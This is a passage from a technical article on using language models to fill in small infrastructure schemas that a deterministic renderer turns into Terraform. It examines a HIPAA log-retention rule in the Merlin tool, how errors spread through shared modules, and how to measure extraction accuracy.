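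Providers may well raise these limits, and a developer can split a large schema into several requests, so the better reason to keep the schema small is to exclude bad settings. A schema for the whole of AWS would have to allow whatever AWS allows, including `block_public_acls = false`, so it would prevent misspelled settings but not bad ones. Palavalli and Santolucito give the extreme example of an empty file, which always satisfies the schema but is never what the user wants. Whoever writes a blueprint can leave out every choice they don't want users to make, which is partly why a schema can have only four fields.

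### Checking the values and asking for the rest

After the model has finished, an ordinary program checks the specification again. This check is needed even with constrained decoding because both companies list exceptions to their guarantees. The model may refuse the request or reach its length limit halfway through the JSON. Claude's output may also differ from the schema in capitalization, usually after a space. This is unlikely to affect `eu-central-1`, but the program can avoid the problem by ignoring case when it compares values.

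Some rules cannot go into the schema. Anthropic's version does not support a maximum length for text or a range for numbers, so the program has to check separately that a service name isn't too long. It also has to check rules that depend on outside information, such as whether another team already uses the name `todos`, and rules that involve two fields, such as a company's ban on production systems outside Europe.

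infra-x does its checking on a typed representation of the whole system, and its documentation does not mention constrained decoding. A tool can work without it by checking the model's answer afterwards and asking again if the answer does not fit. Constrained decoding saves the repeated attempts.

The program now finds two values missing from the todos specification, and it can ask for them without a model. Scalr, which makes a platform for managing Terraform, does this in its no-code provisioning. After a user picks a module from a list, the software reads the module's configuration and prompts for every required variable that has no value. For the todos region, the program can show the three permitted choices, and the user picks Frankfurt.

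For the size, the blueprint has a default, `small`, and the program could fill it in without saying anything. In infra-x, every blueprint comes with defaults, and the documentation describes no questions to the user. That is convenient for a test system. For a production service, it is safer to show the user all the values before going on:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Service name | todos | Model, from the request |
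| Environment | prod | Model, from the request |
| Region | Frankfurt (`eu-central-1`) | User's answer |
| Size | small | Blueprint's default |

The program can fill in the third column by itself because it keeps track of which values it asked for and which it took from the blueprint. The rest must have come from the model. Someone who knows nothing about Terraform can check these four rows, using the column to find the values that nobody typed, which need the closest check.

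### From the specification to a running service

The model's part ends when the user confirms. infra-x first combines the values with the blueprint in an intermediate representation, a typed description of the services and their connections. For the todos service, this would contain the API, the program and the table, with links from the API to the program and from the program to the table. A check at this stage can catch a link to something that does not exist, a common mistake when models wrote the Terraform themselves.

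The renderer then writes the code. infra-x writes out all the resources and sorts them into files for networking, security, permissions and so on. Support for companies' private modules is on its roadmap but does not exist yet. A renderer that already uses approved modules needs only a few lines:

```hcl
provider "aws" {
  region = "eu-central-1"
}

module "todos_api" {
  source  = "app.terraform.io/acme/rest-api/aws"
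  version = "1.4.2"

  name                = "todos-prod"
  memory_mb           = 256
  deletion_protection = true
}
```

Most of this text is the same for every REST API in the company, including the module's address and version. The renderer joined the service name and the environment to make `todos-prod`. It looked up `small` in a table to get the memory size, 256 megabytes. It also turned on deletion protection, which stops people from deleting the database table by accident, because the blueprint requires it for production systems. The model was never shown this setting, but it supplied the value that the rule depends on. If the model had written `dev`, the database table would have had no protection, and the code would still have been valid.

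The usual validate, plan and policy-check steps come next. The policy checks should rarely find a problem when the modules are approved, and if they do, the fault is probably in a module or in the rule itself. Failure reports should go to the specialists who maintain the modules and rules, because the person who asked for a todos service can't fix either. Finally, somebody approves the plan and `terraform apply` builds the service.

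Tools differ in how much of the process they automate. infra-x writes the files and leaves the user to run the Terraform commands. It can also send the files to Infracost, a program that estimates monthly costs, which gives the user another chance to notice a wrong size. HashiCorp's no-code service starts a Terraform run as soon as the user creates a workspace, the container for one set of infrastructure, according to HashiCorp's *Provision no-code infrastructure*. The earlier the automation takes over, the more important it is that the user has already read the values.

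infra-x supplies a placeholder program for the todos service's Lambda function, which avoids the missing-file errors that spoiled some results in Jouini's and Nekrasov's tests. The developers still have to replace the placeholder with the actual to-do program.

### What a deterministic renderer makes possible

Because the renderer is deterministic, people can test it thoroughly in advance. infra-x saves a copy of each blueprint's output and compares new output with it. If a change to the renderer alters even one line, the test fails and shows the difference. This wouldn't work if a model wrote the code, because the output could differ every time without being wrong.

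Besides these comparisons and the `terraform validate` runs, infra-x's documentation lists tests for individual parts of the program. They cover the form of the requests that infra-x sends to model providers, but none checks the models' answers, so they would all pass even if a model always turned "production" into `dev`. The tool can run its tests without a model, which works well for testing the renderer but can't test the extraction step.

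Determinism also makes changes easier to trace. If somebody changes the region in the specification from `eu-central-1` to `eu-west-1`, exactly one line of the rendered code changes, and the project's history shows who changed which field. With Teplitsky's landing zones, by contrast, each new parameter produced a new design.

However, changing one line of code can greatly change what runs in the cloud. Terraform can't move a database table from Frankfurt to Ireland, so the plan would list a new, empty one. The specification records what somebody decided, but a reviewer can see what will happen to existing systems only in the plan. Two runs with identical code can also produce different plans if someone has changed the infrastructure in between.

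### Why a repeatable model would still make mistakes

Suppose that developers managed to make the model deterministic too, so that the same sentence always gave the same specification. Some mistakes would remain because the sentence does not contain the answer. Say that out of 100 colleagues who type "in Europe", 60 want Frankfurt and 40 want Ireland. A repeatable model that never asks must give all of them the same region, so it will be wrong for at least 40. More generally, if a share $p_i$ of the people who type a sentence want option $i$, the model can be right for at most

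$$\max_i p_i$$

of them. A better model can't beat that limit using the sentence alone. It needs more information, for example from a company rule or from a question to the user.

Other mistakes happen even when the request is clear. Chavan ran his main tests with the model always taking the most probable token, which removes the deliberate randomness from its output. The smallest model still left out the email, which the request plainly included, both without constraints and with either of two constrained decoding programs.

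A repeatable model is also guaranteed to give the same output only when the input is identical. If a colleague writes "the to-do service" instead of "our todos service", the model may choose a different service name. Repeatability would still help developers, who could reproduce a user's bad specification from the original sentence, change the instructions and see at once whether the mistake had gone. Until they fixed the instructions, though, everyone who typed that sentence would get the same bad specification.

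## Who writes the approved modules, and what happens when one is wrong?

A renderer uses the same modules for every request, so whoever writes a module makes decisions for everyone who uses it. In infra-x, people write the blueprints. Merlin, Teplitsky's tool for Google Cloud landing zones, uses a language model to draft this material in advance, and people check it before the tool uses it.

Merlin varies the pattern by leaving out the conversation and the extraction step. An architect fills in a form instead, and no model runs while the program produces the code. The known information about Merlin comes from Teplitsky's own articles and sample output, and there is no known independent test.

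### From a regulation to a line of code

In *Compiled AI for GCP Landing Zones*, Teplitsky divides the work into two phases. In the first, a model drafts a library, or "corpus", from compliance standards, Google's guides and existing modules. The library contains schemas that define the form's fields and defaults, compliance mappings that turn each regulation into required values, templates that lay out the Terraform files, and validators that check the result. Each item enters the library only after a person has reviewed it and it has passed tests.

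In the second phase, the architect describes the organisation, goes through the settings and has the program generate the files. The process that generates them has no access key for a model provider. This phase is deterministic, which anyone can check by changing one setting, regenerating the files and then changing the setting back.

Teplitsky follows one rule all the way through. It sets how long a healthcare organisation keeps its logs, the records of who did what in a system. The source is HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health data, and specifically paragraph 45 CFR 164.530(j), which requires organisations to keep certain documents for six years. The model converted six years to 2,190 days, found the matching field and wrote an entry. Without its two descriptive fields, the entry looks like this:

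```json
{
  "field": "log_retention.default_retention_days",
  "operator": "minimum",
  "minimum_value": 2190,
  "severity": "required",
  "reference": "45 CFR 164.530(j)"
}
```

When an architect ticks HIPAA on the form, the program writes 2,190 into that field of the specification, unless the architect has already set the field. The template for logging contains this line:

```
default_retention_days = {{ values.log_retention.default_retention_days | default(30) }}
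```

The double braces mark the place where the renderer inserts the value. The result goes into a file of inputs for Terraform:

```hcl
default_retention_days = 2190
```

Anyone can trace 2,190 back to the entry and from there to the regulation. If a model had written the Terraform directly, it might have produced the same number, but nobody could have traced it this way.

### Does the regulation cover audit logs?

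The paragraph that the entry cites does not mention audit logs. As of 10 August 2026, eCFR's *§ 164.530 Administrative requirements*, the US government's online copy of the text, requires an organisation to keep its privacy policies and procedures, any communication the rules require in writing, a record of any action or activity the rules require it to document, and the evidence it would need to show that it handled a data breach properly.

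Logs could only fall under the required records of actions and activities. But the paragraph limits these to records required by the Privacy Rule, and the duty to log activity is in a separate part of the regulation, the Security Rule. According to eCFR, section 164.312(b) requires organisations to record and examine activity in their systems but doesn't specify how long they must keep the records. The Security Rule has its own six-year requirement in 164.316(b), which again covers policies and required documentation.

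Specialists disagree about whether audit logs count as documentation. LDM Law's *how long must audit logs be retained* (2023) says the required period is unclear because people interpret 164.316(b) differently. Schellman, a firm that assesses HIPAA compliance, notes in *How Long Should You Retain HIPAA Audit Logs?* (2019) that the US health department, HHS, has never defined which logged events count. It recommends six years as the safest choice if an organisation can afford it, and otherwise a period based on the organisation's own risk analysis. In *HIPAA Records Retention*, however, Meenakshi Datta, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, includes audit logs among the records that organisations must keep for six years.

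Keeping logs for six years also makes practical sense. HHS chose the period because it is the time limit for civil penalties, according to the official explanation reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*. An organisation may therefore need its logs to defend itself up to six years later.

Six years is therefore a sensible setting, but Merlin's entry overstates the law. Its rationale reads "HIPAA requires 6-year retention of audit logs", its severity is `required`, and it cites the paragraph that is less likely to apply. A more accurate entry would cite 164.316(b) and describe six years as a cautious reading. The 2,190-day setting also deletes logs a day or two early, because six calendar years include one or two leap days.

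The setting may also miss some of the logs. Google Cloud's *store log entries* describes two containers in every project. One holds records of who changed the project's settings and keeps them for 400 days, a period nobody can change. The other holds records of who accessed data and keeps them for 30 days unless someone sets a different period. Merlin's field presumably controls the second container. To keep the records of changed settings for six years, the configuration would have to copy them somewhere else, but the output Teplitsky prints has an empty list of additional containers. Another file may deal with this. Merlin Studio's *EU Enterprise Example* (2026), a sample configuration for a European company, includes a separate container for audit logs. But someone who reviewed only the HIPAA entry could not tell whether the finished system would meet it.

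### What stops an architect from choosing less

Although the entry's operator is `minimum`, the program as described does not enforce a minimum. It fills in an empty field and leaves a filled one alone. If $u$ is the architect's value and $m$ is the minimum in the rule, the result is

$$r = \begin{cases} u & \text{if the architect has set a value} \\ m & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

whereas a true minimum would be $r = \max(u, m)$. An architect who has entered 90 days gets 90 under the first formula and 2,190 under the second. Google's service would not object, because Google Cloud's *Configure log buckets* gives the permitted range as 1 to 3,650 days.

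Merlin relies on warnings instead. In *Setting Up a GCP Landing Zone for Organizations with Strict Regulatory Requirements*, Teplitsky explains that the form marks mandatory fields with a red badge. Before the program generates any code, it lists every unmet requirement with a link to the setting that would fix it, but the architect can go ahead without fixing them. In his example, the configuration for a US healthcare provider met 28 of 29 HIPAA requirements. Merlin gave the result an overall grade of A, and Teplitsky describes it as aligned with HIPAA, but he does not name the missing requirement or mention fixing it.

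Leaving the decision to the architect is reasonable when the law is this unclear, but a safer version would require a written reason for going below the minimum and keep that reason with the specification. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a value of 90 days can't tell whether someone chose it deliberately or entered it before considering HIPAA.

Two regulations can also disagree. Merlin applies them in a fixed order. Suppose one requires 2,190 days and the next requires 365. If each rule overwrites the one before, the organisation ends up with 365. If the first value stays, the same thing happens when the order is reversed. Taking the larger number works in both orders, but not every conflict is so simple to resolve. In a later article, Teplitsky gives an example in which the template, best practice, a regulation and the user each call for a different encryption method. He resolves the conflict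 with Python code that ranks the sources. This code is also part of the shared library, so a wrong ranking would affect every customer with the same conflict.

The `default(30)` in the template can also make the retention period too short. Thirty days matches Google's own default and is fine for a start-up with no such obligations. But suppose the HIPAA entry misspelled the field name as `default_retention_day`, without the final "s". The program would write 2,190 into a field that no template reads. The template would find nothing in the correct field and write 30, which Terraform accepts, so the architect who ticked HIPAA would get logs kept for only 30 days. Merlin's reviewers are supposed to check the field name by eye, but a program could compare every name with the schema more reliably. A template with no fallback value could also stop with an error when the field is empty.

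### One mistake, many customers

A mistake in a shared rule reaches every customer who uses the rule, in the same form, whereas a model that writes the code separately for each customer makes varying mistakes. Suppose 200 customers need a retention setting, and a model writing each one separately gets it wrong 5% of the time. About ten customers will have a wrong setting, and the chance that all 200 are right is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.004%. If all 200 instead use one shared rule that has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 95% chance that nobody has a wrong setting and a 5% chance that everybody does.

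In general, for $N$ customers and an error rate $p$, the expected number of wrong settings is $pN$ either way, but the spread is very different. The standard deviations are

$$\sigma_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{N p (1-p)}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{shared}} = N \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which are about 3 and 44 in this example.

People can check the shared rule more thoroughly. Nobody will spend a day checking the log settings of each of 200 organisations, but someone can reasonably spend a day checking one rule that serves them all, which should bring the error rate well below 5%. A shared mistake is also easier to find after release. If each organisation has a 1% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. A single report is then enough to correct the rule for everyone, whereas with separate mistakes each affected organisation has to find its own.

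The 87% figure assumes that customers look at the setting independently, which is optimistic. Many people tick a box marked HIPAA to avoid reading the regulation. Mistakes that make a rule too strict are especially hard to notice, because if six years is longer than an organisation needs, the only sign is a higher storage bill.

### Checking what a model drafted

The scanner findings in Shaw's human-written templates suggest that people make mistakes in modules too, so review matters whoever writes the first draft. Teplitsky's articles differ on how much of the review people do. In the one that traces the HIPAA rule, a person compares each entry with the source paragraph and checks whether the model invented a clause. But Teplitsky's own paraphrase of the paragraph adds that audit logs are part of the documentation, so the reviewer apparently shared the model's reading. In the later article,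 Teplitsky considers it impractical to hire lawyers to read JSON, and testing relies mostly on one model checking another, though people plan the tests, write the prompts and judge the answers.

He suggests giving the same prompt to several models and comparing the results, but this is a weak check for the retention rule. The claim that HIPAA requires six years of audit logs is common enough that Schellman wrote an article to qualify it, and models trained on similar text may well all repeat it. He also suggests having a model compare each entry with its source, which is more promising if the model is given the source. For the HIPAA rule, the model worked from its training data. The later article includes an example prompt, for rules that detect insecure code, that has the model fetch the original document, record when it did so and stop if the download fails. If the HIPAA entry also quoted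 the sentence it was based on, a reviewer could see within a minute that the sentence does not mention audit logs.

Some entries are not based on any regulation. Merlin's starter budget of $1,000, for example, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of spending, comes from the model's summary of common practice. Teplitsky notes that such an entry looks no different in the library from one based on a law. Labelling the two differently would take little effort and would let architects see which defaults they can change freely.

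Tests can catch mistakes that reviewers miss, if somebody knows the right answer. Trooskens and colleagues had a model generate code for 400 tasks in advance. All the code passed their syntax and execution tests, but it gave wrong results in 16 cases, which they found only by comparing the output with known correct answers. For the retention rule, someone would have to work out the correct answer independently of the model. A tester who also multiplied six by 365 would get 2,190 and pass the entry.

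Teplitsky also recommends the snapshot tests that infra-x uses, which compare new output with saved output, and calls them a "golden test suite". These tests only detect changes, so they miss a value that was already wrong when the output was saved. They are mainly useful when someone corrects the library. A maintainer who changes 2,190 to 2,192 can confirm that the correction changes only the retention period before any customer receives it.

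### Getting a correction into systems that already run

Fixing a module in the library does not fix the systems already built from it. The todos service in the earlier example is pinned to version 1.4.2 of its module, meaning it uses that version until somebody changes the number. Pinning prevents a new fault from reaching the service unannounced, but it also leaves an old fault in place. To upgrade, the service's owners change the number to 1.4.3, read Terraform's plan and apply it, ideally on a test system first. Within one company, the team that maintains the modules can search for every use of the old version and propose the change to each owner.

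The plan needs careful reading even if the correction is small. If the module's authors have also renamed the database table in their code, Terraform treats the old name as deleted and the new one as added, so it plans to destroy the table and create an empty one. Authors can prevent this by adding a `moved` block, which specifies that both names refer to the same table, but they may forget to write it.

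Merlin's customers have more to do because they receive finished files with no link to the library. They have to regenerate the files with the corrected version and redo any manual changes, such as filling in their account numbers. The disclaimers in Merlin Studio's sample leave deployment, testing and maintenance to the customer. An older Google Cloud template engine for healthcare systems also produces Terraform that no longer depends on the engine. This independence protects customers if the tool disappears, but corrections don't reach them automatically. Merlin also lets people work as guests without giving an email address, so its maker may be unable to warn some people who used a faulty rule.

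Correcting the retention period from 30 days to 2,190 preserves logs from then on but does not bring back those already deleted. An organisation can lock a log container to stop anyone from shortening the period later. According to *logging project bucket config*, a reference page for Terraform's Google plug-in, nobody can change the period of a locked container, and nobody can delete the container until it is empty, so locking would also make a wrong number permanent. Merlin's template leaves containers unlocked unless the architect chooses otherwise, which is sensible while the library's numbers may still change.

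The regulations change too. Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, reports that in November HHS issued a final rule modifying the Privacy Rule, almost six years after proposing it. The retention paragraph belongs to the Privacy Rule, so Merlin's maintainers now have to check whether their HIPAA entries still match the law. Such changes are slow and public, which matters because Teplitsky argues that a library like his cannot be built on sources that change daily.

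A proposed revision of the Security Rule would be harder to follow. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), from a trade group for makers of health-record software, objects that the proposal requires encryption in line with "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. If HHS adopts that wording, the correct encryption setting could change while the text of the regulation stays the same, and maintainers who watched only the regulation would miss the change. HHS has taken the final rule off its current agenda, and the association expects no decision before July 2027.

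### Why shared libraries have fallen short

Few infrastructure libraries are shared widely, which is odd if one team can do this work for thousands of organisations. Kief Morris, the practitioner who let an agent operate his cloud system directly, writes on his site Infrastructure as Code that he thinks the many attempts at shared libraries have never come close to the package systems programmers use for ordinary software. He suggests that infrastructure code may be too brittle, or organisations' requirements too particular. The retention rule fits the second explanation, because a cautious hospital, a clinic worried about storage costs and a start-up would each want a different period. A module with an option for every difference ends up nearly as complicated as the cloud service underneath it.

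Morris thinks agents may change this because they can adapt a working component to one organisation's needs, which a fixed library cannot do. He tried this on a small scale when he moved his system to a new account and had Claude build the new version by copying the relevant parts of the old code. He estimates starting from a specification would have taken much longer. Osterman (2026), in *Why Terraform Is More Relevant Than Ever in the AI Era*, also expects AI to make tested, reusable modules more valuable, though he runs a company that builds infrastructure with such modules.

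Adapting a module makes it harder to maintain. If 200 organisations each have an agent rewrite the logging module, they can no longer get a correction by changing a version number. At each organisation, an agent would have to work out how to apply the correction to the altered copy, and a person would have to review the result. Agents may reduce this work enough to make adapting modules worthwhile, but no known study has measured it. Until one does, it is safer to leave the module unchanged and put an organisation's adjustments in separate code around it.

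## Why is the extraction step easier to evaluate than generated code?

Anyone who relies on such a system will want to know how often it builds the wrong thing. When a model writes the Terraform itself, people can only find out by examining finished programs. With a specification in the middle, they can test two things separately: how often the model fills in wrong values, and how often the renderer turns right values into wrong code. A wrong result requires at least one of these errors, so

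$$P(\text{wrong result}) \le P(\text{wrong specification}) + P(\text{wrong code} \mid \text{right specification}).$$

If 3% of the specifications for the todos service are wrong, and the renderer mishandles 0.1% of the right ones, at most 3.1% of the results are wrong. This limit holds whether or not the two kinds of error are related. It covers only what the schema can express, so a requirement that has no field must be handled separately.

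A team can measure the second term before the system has any users. The todos schema allows three environments, three regions and three sizes, which makes 27 combinations, and a test program can render all 27 and check each plan. The only other field is the service name, and a few awkward names will cover most of what can go wrong with it. Larger schemas have too many combinations to test them all, since 20 fields with three values each have about 3.5 billion. Testers can then settle for covering every pair of values from different fields. There are 1,710 such pairs, but each rendering covers 190 of them, so a few dozen renderings are enough.

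The first term depends on how people phrase their requests, so measuring it takes conversations and a known right answer for each.

### Comparing values instead of programs

Comparing text is an unreliable way to score generated code. Two Terraform files can create the same bucket even when almost every line differs, and changing one word, such as `true` to `false` in any of the four switches, can reverse a setting. Jouini's benchmark therefore needs a hand-written check for every task.

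A few lines of ordinary code can compare two specifications, because a field such as the region either matches `eu-central-1` or doesn't. The closest established test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a model turns a request into a function call. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that BFCL's simplest tasks involve one function and one call, so the difficulty lies in filling in the arguments. In the scoring that *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes, a program sorts the fields, puts numbers into a standard form and, where order doesn't matter, sorts the calls. It then gives one point for an exact match and none otherwise.

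Free-text fields are harder to evaluate. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers "United States" where the key has "American" gets no credit. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each field a scoring rule: an exact match for identifiers, a margin for amounts, and a language model's judgement for names such as "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation". The last rule relies on a model that can make errors of its own. A blueprint can mostly avoid these problems by offering listed values, as the todos schema does for three of its four fields. For the service name, testers can list every acceptable answer, such as `todos` and `todo-service`.

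### What to count

The table shows the todos request again ("production, in Europe", with no size mentioned) and two invented answers.

| Field | Right value | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service name | `todos` | `todos` | `todos` |
| Environment | `prod` | `prod` | `null` |
| Region | `null` | `eu-central-1` | `null` |
| Size | `null` | `null` | `null` |

Both answers have three of four fields right, so accuracy per field is 75% for each. Neither specification is right as a whole. Dialogue researchers call the share that is right in every field *joint goal accuracy*. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) computes it over all $N$ turns of the test conversations, as

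$$\text{JGA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_t = S_t],$$

where $\hat{S}_t$ is the model's record after turn $t$ and $S_t$ is the right one. *Beyond More Context* (2025) reports the average per field too, but relies on the joint figure because the average is often so close to its maximum that it no longer separates good systems from mediocre ones. For infrastructure, the record at the end of the conversation matters most, since that is the one the program renders.

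Neither measure distinguishes answer A from answer B, although their errors have different consequences. B missed the environment, so the program will detect the missing value and prompt the user for it. A invented a region, and that error will go through unless the user catches it in the confirmation table. Ferguson and colleagues therefore count missed and invented values separately. This requires a way to record that the conversation didn't specify a value. The todos schema uses `null`, and *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) uses a special "not filled" symbol in records that a model extracts from patients' phone calls.

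Evaluating extraction separately can show where errors come from. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026) compares two ways of interviewing psychiatric patients before extracting yes-or-no facts. Accuracy was 84.8% with a standard form and 95.4% with questions guided by a language model. In both cases, more than 99% of the values the system filled in were correct. Nearly all the difference came from facts the form didn't cover, so a better extraction model would hardly have helped.

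Errors also differ in what they cost. If field $i$ is wrong with probability $p_i$ and an error there does damage $c_i$, the expected damage per request is

$$\sum_i p_i c_i.$$

Suppose a wrong size wastes $20 before somebody notices, and writing `dev` instead of `prod` costs $5,000 on average because it leaves the database without deletion protection. A 2% error rate for size then costs 40 cents per request, while a 0.1% error rate for the environment costs $5. A team's damage figures will be rough guesses, but the team can still use them to decide which field to work on first.

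### Small error rates add up

If a model gets each of $n$ fields right with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the whole specification is right with probability $q^n$.

| Fields | 99% right per field | 99.9% right per field |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

A model that is good enough for a small web service can be useless for a landing zone with hundreds of parameters. Merlin collects those parameters through a form instead.

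Errors in different fields are rarely independent in practice. A model that misidentifies the service the user means will get several fields wrong at once, and when errors cluster in this way, more specifications are fully correct for the same accuracy per field. With 20 fields at 99% accuracy each, between 80% and 99% of specifications will be fully correct however the errors are related, so the 82% in the table is close to the worst case.

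*FormBharo* (2026) measures this effect in a voice agent that fills in forms for people in rural India. After each turn of the conversation, a language model extracts values, and a rule-based program processes and then stores them. When the researchers replaced accurate transcripts with the output of three speech recognition systems, the typical model's accuracy per turn fell by only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points, but its share of correctly completed forms fell by 7.4 to 13.6 points.

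The rule-based program also corrected some of the model's errors. On accurate transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.96% of turns right but completed 100% of the forms, because its only mistake was writing numbers as text, which the program converted. GPT-5.5 got 99.79% of turns right but completed fewer than 100% of the forms. A test should therefore score both the model's raw answer and the specification after the program has cleaned it up.

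Having the model fill in fewer fields also helps, because only the fields it fills in count towards $n$. Microsoft (2026) describes a system for turning logs into documents in which a list marks the fields that need a model. Ordinary code fills in the rest, then merges in the model's answers using the identifier of the original log entry, so people can trace each of the model's decisions to its source. If ordinary code could fill in 12 of a specification's 20 fields, the model would fill in the other eight, and with 99% accuracy on each it would get all eight right 92% of the time.

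### How accurate are models at extraction?

In benchmarks of structured extraction, models are much better at following a schema than at finding the right values. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on questions about text, each with a schema for the answer. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.9% of 5,000 cases, but only 82.5% of its values matched the answer key, and only 48.6% of its records were entirely correct. When the researchers tried constrained decoding with three models on meeting transcripts, the accuracy of the values changed by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

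Other collections show the same gap between following a schema and getting the values right. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), annotators checked 100 records that a small OpenAI model had extracted from web pages. All the records followed their schemas, but the annotators changed 272 of the 858 values. In *SO-Bench* (2025), which uses images, the best model followed the schema nearly 98% of the time, but no model got more than 20% of its records entirely right.

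These figures would be alarming for infrastructure, but they come from tasks that are harder than filling in a blueprint. Many of Singh's questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, the answers are often free text that must match word for word, and the models ran with reasoning switched off wherever possible. On the meeting transcripts, the best model matched only 23.7% of the values. FormBharo's task, which involves short answers to known questions, is closer to filling in a blueprint, and its results are far better. Nobody appears to have published such a test for infrastructure requests, so a team has to measure how accurately a model fills in its own blueprints.

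Conversations add a difficulty that single requests don't have, because people change their minds. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied what happens inside eight open models when a user replaces one value with another. They hid the mention of the old value from later steps of the computation and measured how the model's preference changed. After the user replaced the old value, its mention still pulled the model towards it, though less than half as strongly as when the value was current. Four turns after the change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one.

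Dokme and Heck also built pairs of conversations that were identical except for a final cue that decided which of two values applied. A model passed a pair only if it chose correctly in both conversations. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 2.7% of pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed 72.1%. infra-x suggests a model of the smaller size. The test is also easy to copy. For example, one conversation could end with "actually, make that Ireland" and the other with "no, Frankfurt is fine".

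Omitted values had several causes. Of the Qwen model's 687 omissions, 230 occurred where its internal state showed no sign that the user had set the field. In another 197, the model had registered the field and did not favour a wrong value for it, but left it out of the database query. A schema that requires every field should help with those 197, since the model must write the field's name and then something after it. Dokme and Heck's remedy was a program that reads the model's internal state and edits the query. On MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains, it raised the share of exactly right queries from 31.8% to 62.1% across five models.

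### The compiled AI experiments

In April 2026, Trooskens and colleagues published two experiments that compare whole systems instead of models. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company that sells such systems. All the experiments used Claude Opus 4.5.

In the first, code the model had written in advance gave the right function call in 384 of 400 BFCL tasks, or 96%. Running the code used no tokens, while having a model answer directly used roughly 550 per request. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, so this approach had used fewer tokens overall after about 17 runs, and 57 times fewer after 1,000.

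Those savings assume that all 1,000 runs repeat the same request. A BFCL task consists of one particular request, with its values already in the sentence. Trooskens and colleagues measured reproducibility on 1,000 identical inputs and report no runs on newly worded requests. "Zero runtime tokens" therefore means that repeating a request the model has already interpreted uses no tokens. A request for a different service in different words needs a model again. The pattern described here has the same limit, so the 57-fold saving would only apply to a team that built the same thing repeatedly.

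The 96% is more relevant because it measures how often the model understood a request, but it may be too high. The code that Trooskens and colleagues released allows up to five attempts per task and retries after a failure at any stage of testing, including the last, which compares the output with known answers. If the BFCL runs used this loop, the model may have corrected some answers only after the program had checked them against the known answers, which don't exist for a new user's request.

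The second experiment used 5,680 invoices with poor text recognition and hundreds of different layouts. Scores for key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, were as follows:

| System | Key fields right | Line items right |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions (fixed text patterns, no model) | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Model handles each invoice directly | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Compiled program calls the model only to extract fields | 80.0% | 80.4% |

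Moving everything except extraction into fixed code did not change accuracy on key fields, because the limit was how well the model read the invoice. Extraction still needed a model, since regular expressions found only about one customer name in ten. A 20% failure rate would be unacceptable for infrastructure, but scanned invoices are a poor guide to how well a model reads a typed sentence and picks from three regions.

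### Extra checks filter more than they correct

Developers often respond to extraction errors by adding layers of checks, such as running the model several times and taking a vote, or asking it to review its own answer. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, tested six such layers. Voting and self-correction only held back records that looked doubtful and did not recover the right values. Replacing the model's answer with a deterministic lookup helped more. The quality of the first extraction limited how many good records came out.

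Filtering out wrong specifications can look like correcting them. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 specifications right, and a vote then holds back 120 of them, 80 wrong and 40 right. Of the 880 that pass, 860 are right, so accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 98%, but the system delivers 40 fewer correct specifications. InfoQ recommends tracking the number of correct specifications delivered, called the yield, alongside accuracy.

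A low yield is less of a problem here than in a nightly batch of invoices, because the user is still in the conversation. The program can ask about each doubtful field, and the answer may well supply the right value. But voting misses fields that the model gets wrong consistently. If the model maps "in Europe" to Frankfurt in all five runs, the program won't ask a user who wanted Ireland. A lookup could settle some of these cases, for example by taking the region from a list of where each team's data has to stay.

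### Building a test

The number of test conversations needed depends on how low an error rate the team wants to demonstrate. If the true rate of wrong specifications is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so 300 trials without an error support the claim that the rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the bound is about $3/n$. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free trials, and 0.001% takes 300,000. With three errors in 300 trials, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6% at the same confidence level.

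The calculation assumes that the 300 conversations are a random sample of what users will ask, so ten rewordings of each of 30 requests do not count as 300 trials. The result also applies only to the model, instructions and schema that the team tested, so the team has to rerun the test when any of them changes. Changing the output setting can also affect the result. When Ferguson and colleagues switched on the providers' structured output modes, GPT-5's score on loan agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%.

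Finding rare failures by random sampling takes many samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* observes that models' failures follow strong systematic patterns, so it makes sense to keep a second set of requests chosen to be difficult. This set can include requests where the user changes their mind, requests for regions that the blueprint doesn't offer, and the same request worded in several ways. The two sets need separate scores because the error rate on difficult requests doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

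A test of the extraction step should include reworded and repeated requests, because models are less consistent than a single run suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple questions in groups of four related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat of all four versions. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so the drop for typed requests is probably smaller.

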